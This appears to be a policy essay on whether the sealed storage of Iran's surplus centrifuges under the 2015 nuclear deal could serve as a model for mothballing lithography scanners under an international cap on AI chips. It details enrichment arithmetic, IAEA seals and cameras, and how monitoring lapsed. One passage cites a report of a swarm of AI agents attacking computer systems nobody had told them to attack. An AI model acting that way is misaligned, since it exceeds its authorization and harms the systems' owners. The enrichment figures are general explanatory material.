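# Sealed storage of Iran's removed centrifuges as a precedent for mothballing excess lithography scanners

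## Centrifuges, scanners and the argument from precedent

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Under the deal, Iran took thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of service but did not have to destroy them. Iran kept ownership of the machines and stored them at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran brought some of them back into use.

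Sealed storage might also suit lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips, including the chips that companies use to train AI systems. If states agreed to cap the output of AI chips, some manufacturers would own more scanners than the cap let them run. They could scrap the surplus, at great expense, or keep ownership of it and store it intact and unused under seals and cameras. States tried this with Iran's centrifuges, which were working production machines, and the effort is extensively documented.

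The sealed storage of Iran's centrifuges is a precedent only in the practical sense. In *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the UN Security Council endorsed the JCPOA and decided that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state or for principles of international law. Nobody can therefore cite the deal to show that a state must store its machines. The case can offer evidence about whether such storage works and how it fails.

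### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. Only about 0.7 percent of it is U-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to drive a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent U-235, and a weapon needs around 90 percent. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

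The plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a rotor, a tube that spins tens of thousands of times a minute. The spin presses the heavier U-238 molecules slightly harder against the wall, which leaves a little more U-235 near the axis. Designers increase this small separation by making the gas circulate, for instance by heating one end of the tube, as Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *How a Centrifuge Works*. Gas then flows one way along the axis and the other way along the wall, and U-235 gradually collects at one end, where a thin pipe draws it off.

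A single centrifuge enriches too little, and handles too little gas, to be useful alone. Operators run many side by side to increase the volume, and pass the output of each group to the next to raise the concentration. The connected machines form a cascade, which in Iran typically has 164 to 174 centrifuges. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that exactly the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and that only the piping between them has to change. Turning crated centrifuges into an enrichment plant therefore requires pipes, valves, vacuum pumps and a finely controlled power supply.

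To compare machines, engineers use the separative work unit, or SWU. The unit rests on a value function, which assigns a number to uranium of any concentration *x*:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, so it gives credit both for enriching the product and for stripping the waste. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, all in kilograms, the work done is

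SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

In *Separation Theory*, Barzashka and Oelrich apply this to the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of U-235, the usual stand-in for one bomb. That much U-235 is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing it from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent U-235 left in the waste, takes about six tonnes of feed and 5,360 SWU.

Much of the effort of enriching uranium to weapon grade goes into reaching the level of reactor fuel. By Barzashka and Oelrich's figures, a plant sized to fuel one large reactor could make enough material for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, but enough for 52 if it started from reactor fuel. A state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, therefore depends on its stock of enriched uranium as well as on its centrifuges.

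The model of centrifuge also matters, so a bare count of stored machines can mislead. The IR-1, Iran's first model, descends from a Dutch design that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole in the 1970s. It is about two metres tall, has aluminium rotors and does roughly 0.8 SWU a year, according to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021). The IR-2m is shorter and wider and has two carbon-fibre rotors. Most of the force on a spinning rotor comes from its own mass, so a strong, light tube can spin faster without breaking. Iran claims 6 SWU a year for the IR-2m, but *Beyond the IR-1* cites outside estimates of 3 to 4 in operation. Using those estimates, enriching natural uranium for one bomb would take about 6,700 IR-1s one year, or 1,300 to 1,800 IR-2ms.

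### What a scanner does

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each patterned layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and the scanner projects onto it a shrunken image of a mask that carries the circuit pattern. Other machines then etch or fill the pattern, and the process repeats dozens of times. On an advanced chip, each layer must line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres, so a scanner that switches on may still be too inaccurate to make chips.

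Printing finer patterns requires light of shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 248 or 193 nanometres and focus it through lenses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres, a change that forced engineers to redesign nearly everything. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes a machine in which a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extraordinarily smooth mirrors. A single EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, contains some 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and reportedly cost $350 million as of 2023.

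Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. ASML also leads in DUV, where it competes with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The centrifuge case differs because Iran learned to build its own centrifuges by the thousand, while no chipmaker builds its own scanners.

AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, need the best scanners because their designers pack in as many transistors as they can. According to VerWey, all of the most advanced AI chips in 2024 contained parts printed with EUV. The supply chain for these chips is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory placed beside them.

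DUV still matters for AI, though. Even a chip made with EUV gets many of its layers from DUV scanners. Chinese manufacturers, which the Dutch government bars from buying EUV machines, have also made AI chips with DUV alone by exposing a single layer several times with slightly different patterns. This method is slower and spoils more chips, but a cap limited to EUV scanners would leave it available.

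### What the nuclear deal exchanged for what

Iran agreed to reduce its enrichment capacity and accept inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. According to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, it was to go from nearly 20,000 IR-1 centrifuges to about 6,100, of which 5,060 would continue enriching. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. At 0.8 SWU each, 20,000 IR-1s could do one bomb's worth of work from natural uranium in about four months, while 5,060 would take about sixteen. The stockpile limit restricted how much of that time Iran could save by starting with uranium it had already enriched. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted nuclear-related sanctions on Iran's oil, banking, shipping and trade. The Center for Arms Control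 and Non-Proliferation, in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016), records that this relief began only after the IAEA had certified Iran's steps in January 2016, including the removal of more than 13,000 centrifuges. Each side could reverse its concessions, because Iran still had its surplus machines and the Security Council had written a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if a party complained of serious non-performance.

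### Why some people want to cap AI chips

The usual motive is fear of losing control of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are on course to build AI far smarter than people before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that human extinction could follow. They propose a halt led by the United States and China. Their plan centres on chips because frontier AI needs thousands of them, and they are expensive, specialised objects that inspectors can find and count. The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that limiting what complex software can do looks nearly impossible, but controlling the computing power behind it is much easier.

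If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary, gives the clearest reason for looking beyond AI chips to the machines that make them. The chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for many. The drafters worry especially about a country that joins a treaty, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraws. They would let monitored production continue, but ban all new AI chips if monitoring failed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists intermediate measures, including a maximum number of chips per factory and the verified shutdown of particular factories.

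How far an agreement should go depends partly on how quickly a country could break out of it, as it did with Iran. Scher and colleagues think that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that supplies them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. They still chose a more permissive design, which keeps existing chips in use and relies on verification and enforcement. Sealed storage of surplus scanners would fall between letting the industry run under monitoring and dismantling it.

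No such cap is close. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected an AI slowdown in September 2026, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Even people who want slower progress may oppose a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and an attack by a swarm of AI agents on computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to keep its export controls.

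### The argument in five premises

Suppose states agreed on a cap. According to the argument from precedent, they could leave surplus scanners intact under seal, and no party could use its stored machines to gain a dangerous lead before the others had time to act. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Inspectors can identify and count the excess machines. They need to know how many each party owns, where those machines are, and how many the agreement lets it run. How exact the count must be depends on how much one machine can do. An IR-1 would need some 6,700 years to do one bomb's worth of work from natural uranium, so an error of ten machines in a count of Iran's centrifuges is harmless. The tolerable error for scanners depends on how many AI chips one scanner can help to make in a year.

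2. Seals and surveillance would reveal the removal of a machine. A seal in this sense is a device that shows whether someone has opened or moved a thing. It is not a lock, and a party willing to be seen can cut it in seconds. The premise is therefore about warning, and it holds only while inspectors can check the seals and see what the cameras have recorded.

3. Restart takes longer than other states need to respond. Let *R* be the restart time, from the breaking of a seal to normal production on the machine. Let *d* be the delay before inspectors notice and report the break, and *a* the time other states need to agree on a response and carry it out. The premise is that *R* > *d* + *a*. Negotiators can work on any of the three terms: they can remove parts so that *R* grows, pay for live monitoring so that *d* shrinks, or settle the penalties in advance so that *a* does. Production is also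 not yet a bomb or a trained AI model, and the time in between gives the responding states a further margin.

4. No unsealed capacity can take the place of what is in storage. A party might hide machines from the start, build or buy new ones, or get more out of those it may lawfully run. Better models make this easier, since a state that can build IR-2ms needs only about a quarter as many machines to replace its stored IR-1s. With scanners the possible substitutes include new deliveries, DUV machines doing the work of EUV ones, and chips stockpiled before the cap took effect.

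5. Owners will accept storage and keep to it. In Iran the owner was the state itself, and it was paid in sanctions relief. Most scanners belong to companies, which bought them to earn money and would want compensation for leaving them idle. Keeping to the bargain is a separate matter from accepting it, because a party that leaves an agreement openly has no need to deceive anyone's cameras. Iran had given notice of its own terms: the Security Council's resolution records its statement that it would treat the return of UN sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

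## What Iran had to remove and where it was kept

### What counted as excess

Under Annex I of the nuclear deal, which the UN Security Council endorsed, Iran could run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in no more than 30 cascades at Natanz for ten years. Every other centrifuge in the main plant there was excess, whatever its model or condition, and Iran had to put it into storage. Inspectors could therefore start counting before the parties agreed on how much enrichment Iran needed.

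Because a limit on numbers alone would have left gaps, the deal also required the 30 cascades to keep their existing configuration, so that Iran could not re-pipe them to make bomb material. Iran also agreed that for 15 years it would install centrifuges only at the places and for the purposes named in the deal. A cascade anywhere else would be a violation even if Iran was running fewer than 5,060 machines at Natanz.

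The main plant has two underground production halls. Iran had planned Hall A for about 25,000 centrifuges and had installed 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms there by October 2015, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). Iran had not yet given the IAEA a design for Hall B, which became the store for the removed centrifuges. Crews could move machines between the halls without leaving a site where inspectors already worked.

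Much of the excess had not been enriching uranium. Iran was feeding gas into 54 of the 90 IR-1 cascades in Hall A, and those 54 contained 9,156 machines. The other 36 were receiving no gas, and the IR-2ms in the hall never had. So the deal cut the number of machines installed in Hall A by 69 percent, but the number enriching uranium by only 45 percent. Chipmakers would probably find storage more painful than Iran did, because they seldom leave a scanner unused.

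Iran also expected to need Hall B again. After year ten, it was to start installing infrastructure there for the IR-8, a newer centrifuge. To prepare, it could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from the end of year eight, but without rotors until the end of year ten. The new machines would go to a separate store above ground. Storage in Hall B was therefore one stage in a timetable that ended with a larger enrichment programme. If a cap on AI chips had no end date, scanner owners would have less reason to accept storage, since they might never get their machines back.

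### The pipes and power supplies

In September 2014, ten months before the deal, the negotiators considered leaving most of the centrifuges in place and removing the pipes between them. The talks had stalled because Iran opposed a sharp cut in its 19,000 machines. Fox News reported that diplomats described Iran as cautiously receptive to the idea. According to a New York Times article quoted in Hot Air's *New face-saving U.S. move in Iranian nuke negotiations* (2014), the plan would let Iran claim that it had not given in on the number of machines. Experts at American nuclear laboratories had told the Obama administration that removing the pipes would gain meaningful time.

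Iran had to remove both centrifuges and the equipment that served them. For the excess cascades in Hall A, this equipment included the sub-headers, which are pipes that distribute gas to the centrifuges and collect the enriched and depleted streams. It also included the valves, which operators use to isolate parts of a cascade, and the pressure transducers, which measure the gas pressure. Iran had to remove the frequency inverters too, which convert mains current into the high-frequency current that drives the rotors and so control how fast they spin. It also had to dismantle one withdrawal station that was already out of service, along with its vacuum pumps and chemical traps. A withdrawal station collects the uranium gas leaving the cascades.

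Removing this equipment did as much to delay a restart as removing the machines, and a state that secretly kept a few hundred centrifuges would still have needed inverters and pipes to use them. But the deal sent the supporting equipment to Hall B too, so the machines and most of what was needed to run them were stored in the same place. To restart, Iran would have had to rebuild the cascades, but not manufacture or buy those parts again.

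Iran had to strip its second enrichment plant, Fordow, more thoroughly. There it also had to remove the excess cascades' electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, and in one of the two wings the blocks the centrifuges stood on. The list for Hall A contains no cabling, cabinets or mounting blocks. Fordow's location may explain the difference. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) describes it as an underground plant fortified to withstand most airstrikes, so other states had more reason to worry about a quick restart there.

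### Machines that stayed in place

Iran kept 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, in six cascades in one wing, but agreed not to enrich uranium there for 15 years. Iran was to work with Russia to convert two of the cascades, which had never contained uranium, to make stable isotopes (non-radioactive forms of other elements). It disconnected these two from the uranium feed and stored most of their pipework at Fordow under IAEA monitoring.

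Iran had to remove only the crossover pipes from the other four cascades. These pipes let one cascade pass its product to another for further enrichment. Iran stopped two of the four cascades immediately and could keep the other two spinning, without uranium, until the isotope cascades were ready. This arrangement resembled the 2014 plumbing proposal but removed far fewer pipes. Iran could restart an idle cascade without bringing in or mounting any centrifuges. It could also use the idle machines to replace any that failed in isotope production.

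Iran's engineers tested new centrifuge models at the pilot plant at Natanz. They could continue testing the plant's full cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s until the deal took effect in January 2016, and then Iran had to move both to Hall B. Iran also moved one of the plant's two IR-1 production cascades, Cascade 6, to Hall B. It had to leave the other, Cascade 1, in place and make it inoperable. Technicians removed the rotors, the controls, and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling, and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

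Cascade 1 was the only cascade that Iran had to disable in this way. In June 2020 Iran told inspectors that it intended to remove the useless casings and their pipes to make room for research (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2020). It evidently preferred using the floor space to repairing the machines.

The negotiators had several methods to choose from and chose intact storage for almost everything. Some 13,500 centrifuges went into storage, about 700 at Fordow were to end up idle in place, and Iran disabled 164 in the pilot plant.

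### How quickly Iran cleared the halls

Iran began removing centrifuges after the parties formally adopted the deal on 18 October 2015. By 15 November it had taken 4,112 IR-1s out of Hall A, about 147 a day, but only 160 IR-2ms, about six a day. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015) takes these rates from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, which concluded that Iran was removing the IR-1s first. Davenport's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (2015) reports that none of the machines removed in those weeks had been enriching uranium.

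Disassembly did not require much skill once crews had practised it. Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director who had supervised similar projects, called it "not much more difficult than changing a set of tires" in the Financial Tribune's *Expert*. His comparison does not show how quickly Iran could reassemble a cascade and get it running.

At the November pace, Iran would have finished removing the IR-1s around the end of December, but the IR-2ms would have taken until April 2016. Iran must have more than doubled its rate for the IR-2ms, because all were in Hall B by 16 January. On that day the IAEA confirmed, in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), that Iran had taken the steps required for sanctions relief.

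Iran moved its centrifuges more readily than it made some of its other concessions. Three days after the deal was adopted, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that Iran would not remove the core of its Arak reactor or ship out its enriched uranium until the IAEA closed its inquiry into past weapons work. Meanwhile, Iran went ahead with removing centrifuges. Davenport quotes the Iran scholar Ariane Tabatabai, who considered Khamenei's remarks posturing and expected Iran to comply in order to get sanctions relief. Even so, the sequence fits the idea that a state gives things up more easily when it can get them back.

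Natanz may also have been easier to clear because crews seem to have done much of the work while no uranium was flowing through the cascades that stayed. Iran had stopped feeding uranium into the plant by 28 October for an annual stocktaking. It was not enriching there on 16 January either, and resumed a week later, according to the IAEA's report of February 2016. The owner of a chip factory might not accept a stoppage of nearly three months while movers took out the surplus scanners.

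Fordow took longer. Iran had removed 258 IR-1s by mid-November 2015, about nine a day, but they were still in the plant's own hall. By January 2016 it had taken out the rest of the excess machines. It then had another year to remove the remaining equipment and complete the transfer to Natanz. On 15 January 2017, one day before the deadline, the IAEA verified that Iran had done so. *Iran sticks to deadline of nuclear deal with centrifuge move* (Murphy, 2017) reports that hundreds of centrifuges went to the underground store. Some of the excess machines may therefore have spent much of 2016 outside Hall B, though the IAEA reported monitoring them continuously.

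### How many machines went into storage

The IAEA's January 2016 confirmation gives no total for Hall B, so the figures below come from subtracting the machines that stayed in place from those the agency's inspectors had counted beforehand.

| Plant | Model | Installed before removal | Left in place | Stored |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natanz, main plant | IR-1 | 15,420 | 5,060 | 10,360 |
| Natanz, main plant | IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 |
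| Fordow | IR-1 | 2,710 | 1,044 | 1,666 |
| Natanz, pilot plant | IR-1 | 328 | 164 (disabled) | 164 |
| Natanz, pilot plant | IR-2m | 162 | 0 | 162 |
| Natanz, pilot plant | IR-4 | 164 | 0 | 164 |
| **Total** | | **19,792** | **6,268** | **13,524** |

Iran thus stored about 12,190 IR-1s, 1,170 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s. These figures leave out any spares that Iran already had and a few dozen centrifuges in the pilot plant's small test cascades, some of which also went to Hall B. They are also based on the assumption that the pilot plant's 328 IR-1s were split evenly between two cascades.

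Other published figures differ slightly. Chin and Lincy give about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms from Natanz and 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow. Their Fordow number is probably too high because they start from about 3,000 machines, roughly the plant's design capacity, while inspectors counted 2,710. Voûte and Lincy write that all but 5,060 of Iran's IR-1s went into storage, which overlooks the 1,044 that stayed at Fordow. The often-quoted starting figure of nearly 20,000 centrifuges covers every model, and about 18,500 were IR-1s.

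None of these differences would change an estimate of Iran's breakout time much, since even 300 IR-1s running for a year would do less than a twentieth of the enrichment work needed for one bomb. The mix of models matters more. The stored IR-1s and IR-2ms could together do between 13,300 and 14,400 SWU a year, at 0.8 SWU for each IR-1 and 3 to 4 for each IR-2m. The IR-2ms were fewer than one in ten of the stored machines but provided between a quarter and a third of this capacity.

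The stored centrifuges had more than three times the enrichment capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s still running. If they had all still worked and Iran could have installed them all at once, they could have enriched enough natural uranium for one bomb in less than five months. The safety of the arrangement therefore depended heavily on how long installation would take.

Chin and Lincy report that in October 2015 Khamenei called for a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, at least 13 times what the IR-1s and IR-2ms stored in Hall B could provide. Iran would have needed large numbers of better centrifuges to reach that level, and it was continuing its research programme to develop them.

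### Replacing broken machines

Centrifuges fail in normal use, so the deal let Iran replace each failed or damaged IR-1 with one from storage to keep its 5,060 machines running. The IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed or been damaged before Iran removed it. Without this check, Iran could have declared working centrifuges broken, drawn replacements from Hall B and built up a reserve elsewhere.

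Inspectors had already made such comparisons under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014. Iran gave them an inventory of the rotor assemblies it kept for replacing failed centrifuges, and the IAEA then checked that Iran was making and assembling rotors only at a rate consistent with replacing its failures.

The JCPOA also barred Iran from producing new IR-1s while it had more than 500 in stock. If the stock fell to 500 or below, Iran could resume production to maintain that level, but it could build no more machines each month than it was losing on average to crashes. The arrangement suited both sides because Iran had free spares and the other parties could insist that it had no need to make more.

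Iran used the rule sparingly. IAEA reports from 2016 show that it had withdrawn no replacements by late May, then took 96 IR-1s by September and another 48 by November. Between March and June 2020 it took 96 more, about two percent of the machines running in the main plant, and it had still not made any new IR-1s as replacements. At 96 a quarter, the stock would have taken about 30 years to fall to 500, three times as long as the rule was to apply. Voûte and Lincy find that neither ordinary failures nor the sabotage of Natanz in April 2021 much reduced Iran's total number of IR-1s.

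The rule gave people legitimate reasons to take machines out of Hall B, so inspectors could not treat every withdrawal as a warning sign and had to match each one to a confirmed failure. In 2016 Iran also took two IR-1 rotors out of storage to test them for making stable isotopes, rather than to replace broken machines. The rotors went to a declared workshop that the IAEA monitored, and the IAEA noted the move in its reports. Such exceptions are harmless while inspectors can track every item, but they would give a cheat a plausible excuse if the records had gaps.

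## How inspectors knew the machines stayed in storage, and how they lost track

Letting Iran take spare centrifuges from Hall B was safe only while the IAEA could account for the rest. The deal gave inspectors the right to check for 15 years. The annex to the UN Security Council's resolution required Iran to permit continuous monitoring of the stored centrifuges and equipment, and to let inspectors into every part of the Natanz enrichment plants, daily if they asked.

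### Counting, sealing and filming

Monitoring starts with a declared inventory. Iran had to list all its rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints between the sections of a long rotor), including those inside finished centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could check the list by counting and numbering the parts. The numbers matter because a count alone would not reveal whether Iran had taken a working centrifuge out of Hall B and put a broken one in its place.

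Inspectors cannot count thousands of machines at every visit, so they seal containers or rooms and check the seals instead. The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap. An inspector passes a wire through the fastening of a door or lid and secures both ends inside the cap. The IAEA records the random scratches on the cap's inner surface beforehand. To check the seal, an inspector removes it and sends it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff look for damage and compare the scratches with the record to rule out a forgery. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, if nobody has tampered with the seal, the inspector knows that the equipment or material inside is intact. Inspectors also put these seals on their own cameras.

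Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal on the spot. The COBRA model uses a cable with many light-carrying cores, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light shone through the cable then makes a pattern unique to that seal. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at each visit, and a mismatch means someone has opened or replaced the seal. The IAEA installs about 2,000 of these a year, usually with metal caps.

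Electronic seals also use an optical fibre, but they test it continually and log the time of any break. Inspectors can read the seals remotely and link them to cameras to match an opening with the footage from that moment. The deal required Iran to accept electronic seals that signal their status to inspectors within the same site.

Cameras can record a break-in that a seal would miss, because a seal protects only one opening and an intruder could cut through the wall beside it. The IAEA's newer cameras have housings that show tampering and batteries that last for long periods without outside power. Three layers of cryptographic protection make it hard for the host state to read or replace the images.

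None of these devices could stop Iran from removing a machine, but the choice among them affects how soon inspectors would find out, and that time is the main part of the delay *d* in the third premise. With only metal seals and monthly visits, a machine taken the day after a visit could be gone for weeks before anyone noticed. Daily visits or a working electronic seal would reduce that to about a day. The Security Council had also asked the IAEA's director general to report serious concerns at any time, so a warning did not have to wait for the next quarterly report.

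The IAEA could report inspectors' findings very quickly. On 4 January 2021 inspectors confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow, and the agency informed its member states the same day. But Iran had announced the step in advance, so the episode does not show whether inspectors could catch a secret removal of machines from storage.

### Why a gap is hard to repair

Inspectors call an unbroken record of this kind continuity of knowledge. When they say how many machines are in a hall, they rely on the original count, the withdrawals they have confirmed, and evidence that no other machines have moved. If that evidence stops, they can no longer vouch for the number, even if nobody has touched a machine.

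If inspectors recounted the stored machines, they could use the rotor numbers to work out which machines were missing, but not where they had gone. Iran could say that the missing machines had failed and that it had scrapped them.

Machines built during the gap are a bigger problem. The number that a state might be hiding is

hidden = stock at the start + built since − scrapped since − found in the recount

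Inspectors can determine the last term themselves, and the first if their original records were good. Unless they watched the workshops, they have to rely on what the state tells them for the middle two. Suppose a state built 3,000 centrifuges during a gap in monitoring and declared only 1,000. An accurate recount would still match the declaration if the other 2,000 were kept somewhere else.

Checking the old seals would not help inspectors account for machines elsewhere, because an intact seal is evidence only about the machines behind it. If the cameras have been off, even that evidence is weaker, because someone could have broken in through a wall without being recorded.

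### Machines that nobody declared

Inspectors could not be certain of the starting stock either. In June 2020 the IAEA reported that all *declared* rotor tubes, bellows and rotor assemblies were under continuous monitoring, but it could not vouch for any that Iran had not declared. Iran had built most of its centrifuges in the decade before the deal took effect. For almost all of that time, according to the IAEA, Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. If Iran had set some rotors aside in those years and left them off its list, counting the listed ones would not have revealed them.

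As a cross-check, inspectors had counted the machines installed in the enrichment plants before Iran removed them. They also monitored the equipment that Iran used to make rotor tubes and bellows, including the machines that shape metal tubes and those that wind carbon fibre into tubes. This monitoring would expose secret production only on equipment that Iran had declared. By 2020 Iran was also making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA was not monitoring, so inspectors could not reliably compare the fibre used with the number of tubes produced.

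If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they could ask to see it, but Iran could delay them for 24 days. The deal gave Iran and the IAEA 14 days to agree on access. The commission that oversaw the deal then had seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. A crew could move crated centrifuges long before then, and rotors that had never contained uranium would leave no traces of it.

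None of this is evidence that Iran hid centrifuges. Iran would have had to hide well over a thousand IR-2ms to make enough material for one bomb a year from natural uranium. A complete list of scanners should be easier to draw up, because few companies make them and those companies know how many they have sold.

### What the monitoring cost

In 2020 the IAEA estimated that its extra work in Iran cost €9.2 million a year. The estimate covered all its work under the deal and the Additional Protocol, including on uranium mines, workshops and reactors. Even if the whole sum had gone on Hall B, it would have been about €680 a year per stored machine. The annual total is also roughly a thirtieth of the reported price of one EUV scanner, so the cost of inspectors is unlikely to decide whether states can store scanners under seal.

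The source of the money could matter more. The IAEA's regular budget covered €5.2 million of the total, and the other €4 million had to come from voluntary contributions by member states. In February 2021, the pledges were enough to last until early January 2022. By September 2025, the estimated cost had risen to €10.4 million, and the IAEA had funding until the end of January 2026. Pledges that run less than a year ahead are a weak basis for inspecting storage that might have to last for decades.

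Monitoring also required money for staff and travel. IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) reports that the number of people assigned to Iran had more than doubled since before 2014. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the IAEA chartered aircraft to get inspectors to Iran, with help from Austria and Iran itself.

### Iran ends the monitoring

Iran began abandoning the deal's limits in May 2019, a year after the United States left, but it kept the monitoring in place for another 21 months. On 23 February 2021 the IAEA reported that every centrifuge in storage was still under continuous monitoring, that inspectors had daily access when they wanted it, and that Iran had withdrawn 97 IR-1s since November to replace failed machines.

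The monitoring ended because Iran withdrew its permission. Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring the government to stop inspections that went beyond its basic agreement with the IAEA. On 15 February Iran gave eight days' notice that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures", which included monitoring stored centrifuges and daily access to Natanz. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had warned four days earlier that the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its role.

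Grossi agreed a temporary arrangement in Tehran for up to three months, which the two sides then extended. The cameras and other devices would keep recording, but the IAEA could not see the data. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that in April 2022 Iran's envoy was still refusing to hand over the memory cards until the deal resumed. Inspectors could have used the recordings to reconstruct what had happened if Iran had eventually released them, but the recordings were useless as a warning because there was no limit on how long inspectors might wait to see them. In November 2021 Albright, Burkhard and Stricker judged in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had become less able to detect the diversion of equipment to undeclared sites.

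Ending monitoring warns other states, but they may disagree about what the warning means. Iran could have been preparing to move centrifuges or simply pressing for sanctions relief, which its parliament had named as the law's purpose. The Security Council's procedure allowed a complaint by one party to restore UN sanctions after 30 days, but no party used it in 2021. An agreement on scanners could settle the response in advance, as the draft treaty article in If Anyone Builds It does for chips.

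### The machines from Karaj

In 2021, four IAEA cameras were recording in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that held machines that make rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. According to The Jerusalem Post, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel destroyed one camera and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. Crisis Group reports that Iran refused that autumn to let the IAEA service its equipment at the site, saying it was still investigating the attack. The IAEA did not get cameras back into the workshop until December.

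In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would make the parts at Esfahan instead. IAEA (2022) records that on 22 January inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj and removed the cameras. On 4 April Iran told the agency it had moved the machines to Natanz. Inspectors visited the same day, found every seal in place and concluded that the machines were not operating.

For 72 days, the seals had shown that nobody was using the machines. They had stayed on while Iran moved the machines, apparently without an inspector supervising. The seals did not prevent the move, and inspectors heard about it only afterwards.

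Inspectors knew from the intact seals that the old machines were idle, but they did not know whether Iran was making centrifuge parts at the new workshop at Esfahan. The IAEA had installed cameras there in January but could not see the recordings, and in April it said that it could not tell whether production had begun.

Iran soon began using the Karaj machines again. On 9 April it asked the IAEA to install cameras at their new location. The IAEA did so on 12 April and then removed the seals, and Iran said the machines would start the next day. Murphy reported in *Iran Moves Centrifuge-Parts Workshop Underground At Natanz, IAEA Says* (2022) that the new workshop was underground in the Fuel Enrichment Plant, which contains Hall B. Because Iran had asked for the change openly, the seals gave other states no warning beyond Iran's own announcement, and at most four days passed between the request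 and the restart.

### The cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, the device that measured enrichment levels at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. They stored the equipment in Iran under IAEA seals. From 10 June nothing recorded what happened to the stored centrifuges. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants regularly, but they could no longer get daily access on request.

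In May 2023 the IAEA set out what it would have to do if Iran returned to the deal. It would need to obtain the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022, confirm that they were complete and genuine, and compare them with Iran's declarations. It would have little to compare for the period after that, because about 11 months had passed without cameras before it put some back in workshops at Esfahan that May. The agency concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge on centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would have to establish a new baseline. Even then, it could not rule out that Iran had made far more of them than inspectors had seen.

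### What became of the centrifuges in Hall B

The IAEA last verified Iran's commitments on stored centrifuges in February 2021. In September 2025 it gave the same date in a table of its last checks on each part of the deal, and noted that Iran had not allowed the checks since. Inspectors lost track of the stored centrifuges even though they still had access to the Fuel Enrichment Plant, where the machines were kept, and were inside it as recently as 27 May 2025, more than four years after the last verification.

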